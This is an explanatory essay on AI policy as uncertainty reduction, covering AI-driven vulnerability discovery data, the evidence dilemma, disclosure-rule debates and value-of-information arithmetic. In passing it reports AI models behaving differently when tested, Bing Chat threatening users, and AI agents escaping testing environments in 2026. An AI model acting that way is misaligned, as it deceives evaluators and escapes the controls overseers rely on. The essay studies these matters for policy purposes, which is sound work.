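# Reducing uncertainty as a goal of AI policy: how regulators can measure and narrow the unknowns about AI capabilities and effects

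## What is unknown about AI, and why governments know less than developers

Reducing uncertainty is one proposed goal of artificial intelligence (AI) policy. Before considering drastic restrictions, a government that adopts this goal uses public money and legal powers to find out what AI systems can do, who uses them and what happens as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) proposed this goal in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argued that policymakers should actively help produce evidence instead of leaving the task to experts.

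Most of the debate concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and coding agents that can do many kinds of tasks. The companies that train the most capable of these systems are called frontier developers.

### Risk and uncertainty

A risk is a possible harm whose probability and size people can estimate. Uncertainty means they cannot reliably estimate one or both. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) makes the same distinction.

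Motor insurers deal with risk. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 drivers and expects, based on its records, 5,000 claims a year at an average of £3,000. The expected cost is £15 million, or £150 per driver, and the insurer can use that figure to set a premium. The calculation works because many similar accidents have already happened.

Nobody has such a record for an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. An analyst can still estimate a probability, but with little evidence to support it. If an attack would cause £10 billion of damage, the expected loss is £100 million a year at a yearly probability of 1 in 100, but £1 million at 1 in 10,000. A protective measure that costs £20 million a year would be well worth buying at the first probability but not at the second. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a well-founded probability needs either a set of similar past events or a precise model, as in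 poker, and that AI risks offer neither. Their argument is most convincing for unprecedented catastrophes. For common harms such as fraud, records exist but are patchy.

### From capability to adoption to effect

Three separate unknowns about AI form a sequence: capability, adoption and effects. Capability is what an AI system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Adoption is how many people and organisations use AI, how much they use it and for what. An effect is a change that AI causes, such as a change in employment, productivity or harm.

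Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path more finely, into four stages: the invention of new methods, the innovation that turns them into products, adoption by individual people or firms, and diffusion through society. Delays can arise at any stage. Factory owners, for example, had access to electric power for decades before it did much for productivity, because the gains came only after they redesigned their factories around it.

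### One case: AI that finds software flaws

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program that an attacker can use to break into or take control of a computer. Security researchers and companies list the vulnerabilities they disclose in a shared catalogue, whose entries are called CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures).

There is little doubt that AI can find flaws in real software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, says that one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in real software for a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. By the summer of 2026 this capability was visible in routine software maintenance. Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier, The Next Web reported, and Microsoft fixed a record 622 and credited AI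 for the surge. Forecasters at FIRST, an association of security teams, found that new CVEs (publicly catalogued vulnerabilities) were running more than 46% above their original forecast. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes the rise to changes in reporting as well as to AI-assisted discovery, so the count is an imperfect measure of what AI can do.

Defenders still could not tell from this whether attackers would exploit the new flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), a report by VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, examined 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026 and found confirmed exploitation of only 14, or 1.3%. Across all vulnerabilities, VulnCheck found 495 with first evidence of exploitation in the same period, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Patrick Garrity, who wrote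 the report, said the data gave no sign that AI-discovered flaws were inherently more likely to attract attackers, CyberScoop reported.

The figures are only partly reassuring. A standard 95% confidence interval around 14 in 1,061 runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%. The percentage could also fall even as attacks increase, because the number of published flaws has grown so quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that exploitation is still growing, though more slowly than the number of published flaws, and apparently happens faster once it starts. The figures also exclude flaws that have not been published. The developer Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its flaw-finding programme, but only 126 had become published CVEs. Some of the rest may be minor, unconfirmed or still waiting for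 a fix.

A larger limitation is that VulnCheck sorted flaws by who had found them, so its figures do not show which tools the attackers used. At the start of November 2026, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) pointed to the surge in discovered flaws, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting old weaknesses rather than newly discovered ones. They used packages, originally built for authorised security testing, in which AI agents probe a target, learn from each failure and try again. The NCSC said that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly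 everything it had seen.

More AI-assisted attacks do not necessarily mean more attacks. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 break-ins in one year, 100 of them with AI, and 1,000 the next year, 400 of them with AI. AI use has quadrupled, but the number of break-ins has not changed. If the total rises to 1,300 instead, investigators still have to work out how many of the extra 300 would have happened anyway, and how many reflect better detection. The tools can also distort the count, because some are easier to detect than others. Those the NCSC described are noisy and so easy to detect, while a stealthier tool might hardly appear in the figures.

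Inferring AI's influence from a rise in crime is no safer. Bengio and colleagues cite a security company's finding that the volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware families had risen by 92.7%. Ransomware is software that criminals use to extort money, typically by locking a victim's files. Bengio and colleagues judged AI's contribution to be limited and probably secondary to other causes, despite the size of the increase and some evidence that criminals were using AI. They concluded more broadly, on evidence from before December 2025, that attackers were certainly using AI but that nobody could say how much this had changed the overall scale and severity of attacks.

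### What data can and cannot resolve

The number of last quarter's reported attacks that involved an AI agent is fixed, and a regulator could get close to it with standard reports from victims and investigators. Narayanan and Kapoor call this sort of uncertainty epistemic and compare it to the case of the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether the asteroid was on a collision course was already settled. The 2% reflected imprecise measurement, and further observations resolved the uncertainty.

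An analyst who puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10% is in a different position, because the outcome depends on future events and choices. The same is largely true of the number of AI-assisted attacks in 2028, which depends on which models companies release, how quickly organisations repair their systems and what criminals find profitable. The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage but warns that this "is not a given". David Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, has said that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. Both may be right, since they are talking about different periods. Present-day data can help analysts judge which outcomes are more likely, but it cannot determine which one will happen.

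Some disagreements would remain even with complete information. A developer can stop its models from answering questions about hacking, which obstructs attackers but also defenders who need the same help. Two officials might agree on how many attacks this would prevent and how many defenders it would hinder, and still disagree on whether to require it, because one gives more weight to preventing harm and the other to people's freedom to use a lawful tool. A statistical agency can tell them what the trade-off is, but it has no method for making the political choice.

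### Who holds the information

Developers know the most about what their models can do. Their staff know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model performed on internal tests. Outsiders learn mostly what the company decides to publish. Leading companies also have internal models more capable than their public ones, as Bengio and colleagues note, so a government that tests only released models misses the most capable ones. Independent researchers can rarely build a comparable model to check for themselves, since developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

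Developers also hold much of the evidence on how AI is used. Many people reach a model through its developer's servers, where the company can log their requests. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. Governments without their own source of information about the attack depended on the company to look for the misuse and disclose it. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information private, including security and protecting intellectual property, but secrecy can also conceal questionable practices, such as training on copyrighted material without a licence.

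But developers don't see every use or effect of their models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on their own machines without the developer seeing how they use it. According to the NCSC, the recent rise in attacks owes much to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. Governments also have sources that companies lack. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* belongs to a series of assessments that combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources. If a customer uses a model to write malicious code and then attacks a hospital, the developer may notice the suspicious customer without learning that the hospital lost its records, and the hospital's regulator may learn of the loss without finding out which tool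 the attacker used.

Some things about AI are unknown even to its developers, so governments would not learn them even if developers disclosed everything they know. Pre-release tests do not reliably predict what a system will do in use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Outside teams have reportedly gotten some models to show greater hacking ability than pre-release tests had measured. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to behave differently when tested.

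Governments rely largely on statistical agencies for data on firms and workers, and the figures arrive late because the agencies have to draw a sample, wait for replies, check them and publish. When Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé wrote about AI adoption on 4 December 2026, their figure for firms was for 2025. AI changes considerably in that time, so a year-old survey describes what firms did with weaker tools. In the year before the 2026 safety report, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from those that take a human programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour.

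### The evidence dilemma

AI systems change quickly and evidence about them arrives slowly, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early, on limited evidence, risk adopting ineffective or even harmful measures that may become entrenched, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to harm. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that developers hold and others do not. They add that competition between companies and slow institutions make matters worse, and would do so even if the evidence were available.

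The software flaws show the risks of both acting early and waiting. If a government had restricted flaw-finding models in July 2026 because of the Oracle and Microsoft figures, it would have taken a useful tool from the people doing the repairs when the expected wave of attacks had not come. But a government that took VulnCheck's figures as a reason to wait could have been poorly prepared when AI-assisted attacks began to climb in September. The next decision may be no easier. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* was published in December, and evidence of what attackers do with the new capability will again come later.

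Reviews of the evidence are delayed in the same way. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they were issuing an interim update because one report a year could not keep up. Pressure to decide has grown since then, particularly after AI agents from several leading developers escaped their testing environments in 2026.

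The safety report does not recommend a policy, but it does note that China, the European Union and the United States have called for, and begun to introduce, measures that can produce evidence sooner, including safety evaluations, disclosure rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. In February 2026 these measures were too recent for anyone to know how useful they would be in practice.

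## Why reducing uncertainty might come first, and the objections

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor want officials to judge every AI policy partly by how much evidence it would produce, alongside its benefits and risks. This would give learning a higher priority than it has when a government treats safety evaluations, disclosure rules and incident reporting as one part of AI policy among many. They reach this view after rejecting compromise and cost-benefit analysis, two common ways of settling a policy dispute.

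### The argument step by step

Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise fails because the two main camps fear different things. One camp expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and fears losing control of it. The other, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, expects AI to remain a tool and worries more about the people and companies that use it. Licences that confine powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate economic power. Encouraging open-weight models would spread that power, but nobody could recall the models if they proved dangerous. A policy halfway between the two could leave both dangers in place.

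Cost-benefit analysis needs probabilities. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, July 2024) opens by noting that concrete evidence of a threat to humanity's existence may come too late, yet governments have to set priorities and spend little time on threats such as alien invasion. Sound estimates would help, but AI risks have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model to base them on. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

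The second problem, even for people who think rough numbers can guide decisions, is that nobody knows whether some policies would do good or harm. Suppose licensing halves the chance that a company loses control of an AI system, but also leaves thousands of businesses dependent on the same few models. That dependence raises the chance of an equally bad disaster, caused by a shared flaw, from 4% to 4.5%. Whether licensing reduces the overall risk then depends on the original chance of losing control, which nobody can establish. If it was 2%, licensing cuts it to 1%, and the combined risk falls by half a percentage point. If it was 0.2%, licensing cuts it to 0.1%, and the combined risk rises by 0.4 points.

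Narayanan and Kapoor next appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop AI limits freedom, while publicly funding defences against AI-assisted attacks does not, at least not in the same way. They grant that philosophers can dispute the principle, but add that it motivated many of the scholars who opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most capable models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The principle is less decisive than it looks, because a government that allows a dangerous activity also makes a choice on behalf of the people exposed to it, some of whom may reasonably object.

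Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from these steps that governments should prefer policies that people with very different values can accept, and that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the policies' main assumptions proved wrong. Learning about AI does well by both criteria. For example, reports of AI-assisted attacks would be useful to an official who fears superintelligence and to one who fears ordinary crime.

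In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) gave a further reason to watch AI's effects closely. They argued that technical progress is easier to predict than its social consequences. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described what AI would look like by 2026. His technical predictions proved very accurate, but he has conceded that his social predictions got even the direction of change wrong.

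### What a policy of learning would include

The 2025 essay announces five approaches but has headings for only four. One is to fund research on what happens after a model acquires a capability. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety research focuses too much on dangerous capabilities, and that remarkably little work examines how criminals actually use AI. They also want funding for reviews of the evidence and for joint studies by researchers who disagree.

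Another way to reduce uncertainty is to monitor how people use AI and how it fails. Research grants can pay for some of this work, but some may need legislation. Narayanan and Kapoor call such measures "evidence-seeking policies", meaning rules or programmes whose main purpose is to produce information about AI.

Officials can also tell researchers which evidence would help them decide. Several governments and advisory bodies did this in the debate over open-weight models by asking about marginal risk, the harm a technology makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. The fourth approach is to treat a gain or loss of evidence as an advantage or drawback of any AI policy. This can favour either side of a policy debate. Open-weight models, for example, give outside researchers more to study, while a company that keeps its model on its own servers can more easily monitor how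 people use it.

By November 2026 the programme had widened. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research lab called STABL. They still expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI capabilities, which would delay AI's effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. The researchers want to find out whether drug testing could safely go faster, rather than simply accept the delay.

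The newer element is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected scenarios of very sudden progress and saw no need to plan for them. The new lab will measure whether AI is moving in that direction, partly to give early warning if its founders' own model of progress is wrong. Most existing tests use tasks with answers a computer can check, and AI has improved rapidly on those. The lab's evaluations, called CRUX, instead give AI agents long, open-ended projects, including AI research. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the first papers the agents wrote, but those agents were working alone. A company's research could still speed up a great deal if people chose the questions and agents did most of the work.

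### Which rules need evidence first

Narayanan had already signed *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), which says governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt "highly committal policy". The paper does not define the phrase, but a ban on a class of models would presumably qualify, and a request for test results would not. It recommends more research on marginal risk, more transparency, early-warning systems, technical defences and efforts to reduce divisions among researchers. It also proposes a blueprint that would match possible developments to policy responses. People who disagree about how likely large AI-assisted cyberattacks are could use it to agree on what to do if such attacks occurred.

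Critics found this too vague to constrain anyone. For example, one of the essay's four milestones was a classification of AI risks, and researchers had already published one. In July 2025 all 17 authors and three others recommended more definite tasks for governments: incentives for testing before release, public disclosure of safety practices by major developers, monitoring for harm after release, and legal protection for independent researchers.

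In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) start from a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Similarly, a ban on releasing AI models that can find software flaws would be substantive, while a requirement to test models for that ability and report the results would be a process rule.

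Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is not a reason to postpone process rules. If a government knows little because developers do not have to tell it much, waiting for better evidence before requiring disclosure will prolong its ignorance. They list 15 objectives that governments could pursue immediately, none of them tied to a particular risk.

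| Purpose | Objectives that Casper and colleagues list |
|---|---|
| Build public expertise | National or international AI governance institutes |
| Learn basic facts about models and developers | Registration of models; descriptions of each model's scale, intended uses and behaviour; records of computing resources; accounts of security measures; accounts of shutdown procedures |
| Assess risks | Developers' own risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks |
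| Learn from use | Reports on use and effects after release; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
| Make the information count | Access to the documents, in full for authorities and redacted for the public; power for courts to compare developers' documents; protection for whistleblowers |

Nine of the 15 only require developers to document something. Casper and colleagues think a legal duty is necessary because companies otherwise have a reason not to write down what they know. Lawyers commonly warn that an engineer's email about a design fault may help the other side in a lawsuit. If every developer had to keep records, and courts could compare them, a company would have a reason to show that its precautions were at least as good as its rivals'.

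In February 2025, Casper and colleagues credited the European Union with meeting nine of the objectives in full and five in part, and the United Kingdom with meeting only one, for its AI Security Institute. In the United States, California has since enacted a law that will require developers of highly advanced models to publish transparency and safety reports, according to The Daily Upside.

The distinction is less clear in practice than in the food example. A requirement to get an independent assessment before release is a process rule, but if the assessment takes three months, it also bans release for three months. Comparison in court would put pressure on a developer's conduct, not only its paperwork, because the developer could lose a case if its precautions were weak. Opponents also fear that disclosure will lead to tougher rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen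 only if the information persuaded policymakers to act, and that a democracy should not protect itself from such information.

*Be It Enacted*, a proposal for a federal disclosure law, is closer to a pure process rule. The law would require developers of widely used language models to tell the public, among other things, whether they had built political or cultural biases into the models. It would make "no normative declarations" about the answers.

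Some opponents of regulation classify rules differently. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants governments to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of imposing broad requirements on its development. By that standard, a ban on AI-assisted fraud is acceptable despite being a substantive rule, but a broad testing duty for developers is suspect even though it only concerns process. This is why the two sides can agree that a rule is light and still disagree about whether to adopt it.

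### Calls for evidence as a way to delay

Industries that wanted to avoid regulation have often asked for more evidence. Casper and colleagues print three statements with the subjects removed and invite readers to guess which is about AI. In one, a cancer doctor told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In another, from 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third comes from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run the company's campaign of denial, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

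Transformer, a publication on AI policy, pointed out a similar pattern in the debate over SB 1047, where many people calling for evidence-based policy also doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. In effect, they were asking governments not to act on catastrophic risks until more was known.

Casper and colleagues also objected that five of the 2024 essay's 17 authors had company ties that the essay did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. The essay's website later carried a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. The July 2025 article disclosed company ties for three of the five. Casper and colleagues still warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence as part of a single campaign, since the group includes people who disagree about much else.

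The tobacco comparison shows that a request for evidence can be insincere, but not that the evidence on AI already exists. Tobacco companies cast doubt on harms that researchers had documented, whereas some of the most serious harms that people fear from AI have not happened. A fairer test of sincerity is whether those who ask for evidence also support ways to collect it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. In their 2025 recommendations, Bommasani and colleagues also support ways to collect evidence. Andreessen Horowitz's record is more mixed.

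### What disclosure costs, and whether it should wait

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should keep to the existing rules for computer systems until they understand AI's marginal risks. He noted that many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but developers had since released far more powerful models with, in his view, minimal effect on security threats. Fortune (2024) reported his remark that a venture capitalist clearly has a bias, and should have a voice in the debate but not drive it.

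Casado cites academic experts in support, but uses their term "marginal risk" more narrowly. Bommasani and colleagues define it as any additional risk that AI creates compared with existing technologies, whereas Casado defines it as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. If criminals used AI to commit twice as many frauds of a familiar kind, the added harm would count under Bommasani and colleagues' definition but probably not under Casado's.

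Casado's essay does not discuss disclosure rules specifically, but its argument becomes circular when applied to them, because developers hold much of the information a government would need to estimate marginal risk. Experiments are an alternative, but their results can be inconclusive. Suppose researchers ask 100 volunteers to plan a difficult laboratory procedure, giving 50 of them a search engine and the other 50 both a search engine and a chatbot. Ten people succeed in the first group and 14 in the second. The best estimate is that the chatbot raises the success rate by 8 percentage points, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 9 points to an increase of about 25. A government that waited until it understood the marginal risk would have to run a much larger trial, and might have to repeat it for each new model.

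In *AI Model Facts*, Matt Perault makes the firm's specific case against disclosure mandates. He argues that mandates fall hardest on start-ups, which may have no lawyers or compliance staff and would face penalties for mistakes. The arithmetic supports his concern. A report that costs $200,000 to prepare and check would take 0.002% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 4% of the revenue of one that earns $5 million.

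Perault also raises a constitutional objection specific to the United States. Under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, a rule that compels companies to disclose commercial information is most likely to survive in court if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty is not too burdensome. A federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, partly because it made them express opinions. Perault expects rules that make AI developers speculate about future risks to face the same problem. If Perault is right, a duty to report the number of incidents or the result of a specified test would be easier to defend in court than a duty to predict what a model might do.

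Perault's alternative is a short fact sheet, which Axios (2025) reported in April 2025. It could include a model's release date, the cutoff date of its training data, the languages it supports and its scores on established tests. This would help a customer choose a chatbot, but a regulator would learn little from it about security or incidents. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, published later, keeps the disclosures similarly brief. It also proposes that a federal office test models for dangerous capabilities, including help with biological attacks and the ability to evade human control. The firm therefore accepts that government should gather evidence before it restricts AI, but wants more of that evidence to come from public testers and less from developers' disclosures.

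Casper and colleagues answer the objection about cost by arguing that documentation is usually much cheaper than a limit on what a company can build, and that the leading developers have already publicly committed to some of the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. Governments can also exempt smaller companies, as *Be It Enacted* does with separate thresholds for the popularity of a developer's models and its spending on research and development.

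Such thresholds are crude. Bommasani and colleagues objected in 2024 that no solid evidence supported the limits governments had then set on the computing power used to train a model. Casper and colleagues agree that computing power can be a poor guide to risk, but they consider errors tolerable in a registration rule because, at worst, a few companies do unnecessary paperwork. That argument is good for registration but weaker for independent assessments, which cost more and can delay a release. It also leaves out the opposite error, where a small developer's dangerous model falls below the threshold and the government never hears of it.

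### Harms that give little warning

Another objection is that even plentiful evidence may be about the wrong things. Companies choose what to reveal. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft corrected the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on its causes. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure. They can readily detect a language model's openly hostile statements about a group of people, but not the subtler associations that remain after developers train the model to avoid such statements. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about professional exams. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the US bar exam, but that score shows little about whether it could do a lawyer's job.

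Governments can correct some of these biases by requiring incident reports and paying for neglected research, but they cannot collect records of a disaster that has never happened. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even if the chance of disaster on each flight had been 1 in 10, there would still have been a 39% chance of nine safe flights.

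Supporters of precaution see this as a reason to act before the evidence is complete. They argue that when a possible harm is very serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty does not justify waiting. Such a harm could build up slowly, without any single incident that alerts people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI gradually replaces people in the economy, government and culture. Governments and companies currently have to give some weight to people's interests because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that as this dependence weakens, so does the pressure to serve human interests, and that people's eventual loss of influence could be effectively irreversible.

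A gradual change at least leaves time to measure it. A statistical agency could track, for instance, how much public revenue comes from taxes on wages and how many official decisions people still make. But by the time the figures are agreed on, companies that profit from the change might have gained enough political power to prevent a response, a danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject precaution as a general approach because they think governments cannot identify AI's risks well enough before people start using it. They prefer resilience, or preparing society to limit the damage from events that nobody predicted. They also argue that restrictions can create danger. If only a few companies could build advanced models, many services would depend on the same ones, and a single flaw could affect them all. Similarly, malicious programs called worms spread widely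 in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

But if nobody can reliably estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, as they argue, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. They also suggest that governments cautiously promote open-weight models while staying ready to change course, though they acknowledge that such models could make a superintelligence harder to control. That step is harder to reverse than a disclosure rule, which a legislature can repeal, because a government cannot retrieve a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. The case for gathering evidence first is therefore strongest for decisions that a government can postpone or undo, and the same lack of evidence is a reason for more caution before an irreversible release.

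## Choosing which unknowns are worth the cost of reducing

No regulator can study everything unknown about AI. One way to choose what to study is to estimate the value of information, meaning how much a decision is likely to improve if the regulator learns something first. Resolving an unknown has value in this sense only if at least one possible answer would change the decision. Suppose officials would require companies to report cyberattacks regardless of whether AI had assisted 5% or 40% of them. Measuring that percentage wouldn't improve the reporting decision, though it might help with another, such as how much to spend on defence.

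### What a certain answer is worth

Take an invented case in which a regulator is considering a rule to restrict access to AI models that find software flaws. The possible hazard is that these models give attackers a large advantage. If the hazard is real, it will cause £100 million of harm, which the rule would cut to £20 million. The rule costs businesses £30 million either way. The total losses, in millions of pounds, are:

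| | Hazard is real | Hazard is not real |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 0 |
| Rule | 30 + 20 = 50 | 30 |

Suppose a hazard would cause 100 units of harm if it is real, and a rule costing 30 units would prevent 80 units of that harm. If the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the hazard is real, the expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20 without the rule and 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 34 with it, so doing nothing is best. The rule is worth its cost only when the probability is above 30/80, or 37.5%.

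Now suppose the regulator could find out for certain before deciding. It would impose the rule only if the hazard were real, and would lose 50 in that case and nothing otherwise, for an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10. This is 10 less than the 20 it expects to lose without the information. The difference is called the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI:

EVPI = minₐ E[L(a, h)] − E[minₐ L(a, h)]

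Here L(a, h) is the loss from action a when the true state of the hazard is h, E is the probability-weighted average, and minₐ means that the regulator picks the action with the smallest loss. The first term is the expected loss if the regulator must choose without knowing h, and the second is the expected loss if it learns h before choosing. No real study can be worth more than the difference, so the regulator can reject any proposal that costs more than £10 million without looking at its methods.

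### What an imperfect test is worth

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose the regulator can pay for a trial in which security testers try to break into systems with and without the AI model's help. The trial detects 80% of real hazards and gives a false alarm in 10% of cases where there is no hazard.

In 1,000 decisions like this one, the hazard would be real in 200. The test would detect 160 of those 200 and raise a false alarm in 80 of the other 800. After a positive result, the probability of a real hazard is therefore 160 in 240, or 67%, which is enough to justify the rule. A negative result lowers it to 40 in 760, or about 5%, which is too low to justify the rule.

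A regulator that follows the test loses 50 in each of the 160 detected cases, 30 in each of the 80 false alarms and 100 in each of the 40 missed cases. The average is (160 × 50 + 80 × 30 + 40 × 100) / 1,000 = 14.4. Compared with the 20 it would expect to lose without the test, the improvement is 5.6. This is the expected value of sample information, or EVSI. If r is the test result and P(r) its probability, the formula is:

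EVSI = minₐ E[L(a, h)] − Σᵣ P(r) × minₐ E[L(a, h) | r]

The regulator then subtracts the cost of the test. A trial is worth buying at £4 million but not at £7 million.

If the chance of the hazard is 40%, the rule is slightly better than doing nothing, with an expected loss of 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 38 against 40. In 1,000 cases, the test now detects 320 of the 400 hazards and gives 60 false alarms in the other 600. Following it leads to an average loss of (320 × 50 + 60 × 30 + 80 × 100) / 1,000 = 25.8, so the test is worth 38 − 25.8 = 12.2. This is more than twice its previous value because the choice is now close, and a wrong decision in either direction is more likely.

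### Waiting for the result, or acting first

These figures assume that the result comes before any harm. Suppose instead that a share f of the harm occurs while the regulator waits, and the chance of the hazard is still 40%. The delay matters only when the hazard is real and the test detects it, because the harm from a hazard the test misses would happen anyway. Detected hazards make up 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of cases, and in each the late rule fails to prevent 80f of harm. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 25.8 + 0.32 × 80f, or 25.8 + 25.6f. This reaches 38, the expected loss from imposing the rule immediately, when f is 12.2/25.6, or about 48%, so waiting has the lower expected loss only if less than that share of the harm would occur before the result.

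The calculation assumes that a late rule still costs £30 million, as it would if businesses had to buy new equipment. If the cost were an ongoing expense that shrank in proportion to the remaining harm, waiting would be worthwhile until about 86% of the harm had occurred.

The regulator can also impose the rule now and repeal it if the test is negative. How well this works depends on s, the share of the £30 million that businesses cannot recover after repeal. A negative result comes in 62% of cases, so the expected wasted cost is 0.62 × 30s = 18.6s. In the 8% of cases where the test misses a real hazard, the temporary rule still prevents 80f of harm before repeal, which saves 6.4f on average. The expected loss is 25.8 + 18.6s − 6.4f. If businesses can recover half the cost, the options compare as follows:

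| Share of harm before the result | Permanent rule now | Wait for the test | Rule now, repeal if negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 28.4 | 34.5 |
| 30% | 38 | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| 50% | 38 | 38.6 | 31.9 |

With half the cost recoverable, the temporary rule beats waiting once more than about 29% of the harm would occur before the result.

Governments might not repeal a rule once the reason for it is gone. Winter and Bullock (2026) warn in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, that changing course after committing to a regulatory approach can be difficult and costly. If there is a 50% chance that the government will repeal the rule after a negative result, the expected loss in the bottom row rises from 31.9 to about 35. That is still the best of the three options, but at 30% early harm, the same chance of repeal would make waiting better. A government can make the rule more likely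 to end by writing an expiry date into it.

### Irreversible harm and irreversible cost

Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly in environmental policy. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to build on land whose value as wilderness is unknown. The owners can still build later if they leave the land wild, but they cannot restore it once they build. An analysis that uses only the average estimate of the wilderness's value ignores this difference, and so makes building look better than it is. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

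Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) defines it as the expected value of preserving the land if the owners will use later information, minus the expected value if they will not. The temporary AI rule has a similar value. If half the harm would come early and half the cost is recoverable, the early rule has an expected loss of 31.9 when the regulator will act on the test and 38 when it will ignore the test. The 6.1 difference is the quasi-option value of acting early.

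Fisher and Hanemann also caution that an analyst who has already allowed for future learning should not add quasi-option value again as a separate benefit, and that an irreversible action can still be right if its immediate benefits are large enough. Quasi-option value may also be small in practice. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth.

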